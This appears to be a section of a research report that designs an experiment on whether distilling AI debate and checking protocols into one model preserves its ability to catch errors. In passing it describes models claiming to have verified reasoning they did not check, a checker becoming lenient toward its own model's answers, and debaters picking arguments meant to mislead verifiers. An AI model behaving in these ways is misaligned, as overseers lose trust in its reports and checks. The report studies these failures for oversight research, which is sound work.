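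The rate of joint misses, where the maker gets a problem wrong and the checker misses the error, shows how much their failures overlap. Suppose the maker gets 25% of problems wrong and the checker misses 40% of similar errors by other models. If the maker's identity made no difference, joint misses would occur on 10% of problems. A rate of 18% would mean that the checker is unusually weak on this maker's errors. To measure this, every checker has to judge every maker's errors in a fresh session with the maker's identity hidden, as Jin and colleagues arranged for medical images.

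Wang and colleagues tested pictures from two sources and found that their image checker did harm only when it filtered the teacher's pictures.

The test should also identify the errors that only one arrangement catches. If the protocol and the distilled model each catch 240 of 400 errors, they may catch the same 240, or each may catch 100 that the other misses. In the second case, distillation has changed which errors the checker catches, though the catch rate is the same. Two runs of the same arrangement will also differ somewhat, so each arrangement needs repeated runs to measure normal variation.

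Two checkers' mistakes can be correlated even when they overlap little. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Two checkers that each failed independently on 20% of items would share about 11% of the items that either got wrong, so an overlap of 16% could be more than chance.

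### Does the written self-check do anything?

A distilled model may write that it has verified its reasoning without having checked anything. A researcher can test this by deleting the self-check and everything after it, then having the model go straight to a final answer. For comparison, the researcher would rerun the model from the end of the intact self-check, because random sampling alone changes some answers.

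If 6% of answers change in the ordinary reruns and 7% change after the deletion, the self-check had almost no effect on the answers. If 20% change after the deletion, mostly from right to wrong, the self-check was probably correcting errors. A small effect wouldn't prove that the model doesn't check, since it may do some checking without writing it down. But a person supervising the model would know not to rely on the written check.

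### Own errors and planted errors

The test needs errors that the models made themselves, because those are the errors that get through in use and are most likely to fall in a shared blind spot. Collecting them takes a lot of work. The experts who marked proofs for Pandit and colleagues needed about 16 minutes per step. Automatic tests take less work where they exist, as for the terminal agents.

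A test that only compares the final answer with a known one misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight models as monitors of other models' reasoning. Certifying the correct final answer helped them catch many more flawed solutions overall, but there was no sign that it helped them catch flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

Planted errors have a known location, and every checker can look for the same ones. A researcher can also plant kinds of error that the model rarely makes, to see whether a weakness is general or specific to the model's own work. The catch rate on planted errors depends heavily on their type and on the prompt. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model found 31% of omitted steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. The false alarm rate was 20% with both. A prompt aimed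 at omissions found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The experiment should therefore include several types of error and use the same checking instructions throughout.

*FindTheFlaws* is a useful source of errors that experts have already located. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, and the invented language Lojban, with some law questions. The medical set has 160 flawed solutions, all with errors that language models actually made. The science set pairs 191 correct solutions with 191 flawed ones written by experts, and the mathematics set has 95 of each.

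One especially relevant coding test uses arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model explained the problem correctly in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%, though the low human figure suggests that some cases are ambiguous.

The tested model made none of these errors itself, and the people who built the collection warn that planted flaws may differ from those a deceptive or debate-trained model would produce. The data are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. These errors would work best as the planted half of the test, alongside new errors from the original and distilled models.

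### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the protocol catches 60% of errors and the distilled model 50%. If each arrangement is tested on different errors, the number needed per arrangement is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 errors per arrangement and 770 for the pair. A model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong would have to attempt about 1,540 problems to produce 385 errors.

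Showing both checkers the same errors greatly reduces the number of errors needed, because some are easy for both and some are hard for both. If r is the correlation between their successes on individual errors, the test needs roughly 385 × (1 − r) shared errors, or about 193 when r is 0.5. The three *FindTheFlaws* sets with 160, 191 and 95 flawed solutions would together be enough, even without the coding data.

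The original and distilled models won't make the same errors, so the researcher has to save the errors from both and give every checker the full set. The distilled model alone has no separate checking session, so the researcher could put each error at the start of its reply, as in Tsui's experiments, and let it continue from there.

Five arrangements allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. Choosing three comparisons in advance and correcting for multiple testing would raise the number of errors needed per arrangement from 385 to about 513. Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that nothing was lost. With 385 unpaired errors per arrangement, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so a loss of five points could easily go unnoticed.

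### Unfamiliar subjects and further training

A model distilled from debates about number theory should also be tested on errors in geometry, or in a remote field such as contract law. Some of the terminal agents' students did much worse on tasks they hadn't trained on. After training on the teacher's complete runs, Qwen3.5-9B gained about one point on terminal tasks but fell from 62.0% to 36.1% on a different software benchmark. When it trained on the teacher's checks of its own solutions, it fell only to 59.8%. These figures measure accuracy, and nobody knows whether the ability to catch errors also fell.

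The test should also include closely related questions. In their audit of debate distillation, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers on debates in which one debater defended the right answer but chose arguments that would mislead the verifier about a second, related question. On the scientific questions, one verifier improved from 57.4% to 66.3% on the kind of question it had trained on but fell from 62.4% to 49.5% on the related kind. The size of the fall is uncertain because each kind had only 101 questions.

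The audit also found that a verifier could seem unharmed under one wording of a question but do worse under another. It searched for wordings under which the verifier did worse on 222 related questions about stories. For one model, it found at least one such wording for 103 questions after training on the misleading debates, and for 90 even after training on honest ones. The test should therefore present each error under several wordings.

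Developers often keep training a model after distilling it, which could weaken its checking. Dash and colleagues saw a checker become more lenient towards its own model's answers as the two trained together. A good test would train the distilled model for a while with rewards only for its answers, then give it the same saved errors and correct solutions again. The original model should get the same extra training, to separate the effect of the training from that of the merger.

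### Which results would favour which answer

To address the reward argument, the design also needs a second student that trains on the same transcripts and receives a reward for each fault it reports that an outside test or an expert confirms. Without this student, a poor result for the distilled model could just mean that nobody had rewarded it for checking.

| Argument | Results in its favour | Results against it |
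|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The distilled model alone catches about as many errors as the protocol with copies, and mostly the same ones | The protocol with copies catches many more |
| Blind-spot | The outsider catches many more of the original model's own errors than a copy does, but no more of the planted ones | A copy catches as many of the original model's own errors as an equally able outsider |
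| Reward | The student rewarded for finding faults catches more of its own errors without raising more false alarms | The reward mainly makes the student object more often |

The distilled model could match the protocol with copies under both the simulation and blind-spot arguments, so a match alone wouldn't distinguish between them, but the outsider's results would. If the outsider finds few errors that the copies miss, the copies were already checking about as well as a separate model could, and distillation has preserved a useful check. If it finds many, the check that distillation preserved was weak.

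The results could also support more than one argument. A reward might remove most of the errors that the model could recognise but didn't report, while an outside checker still catches errors that neither student ever flags. The reward argument would then be right about the first group of errors and the blind-spot argument about the second. A developer could compare the sizes of the two groups to decide whether to spend money on better training or on another model.
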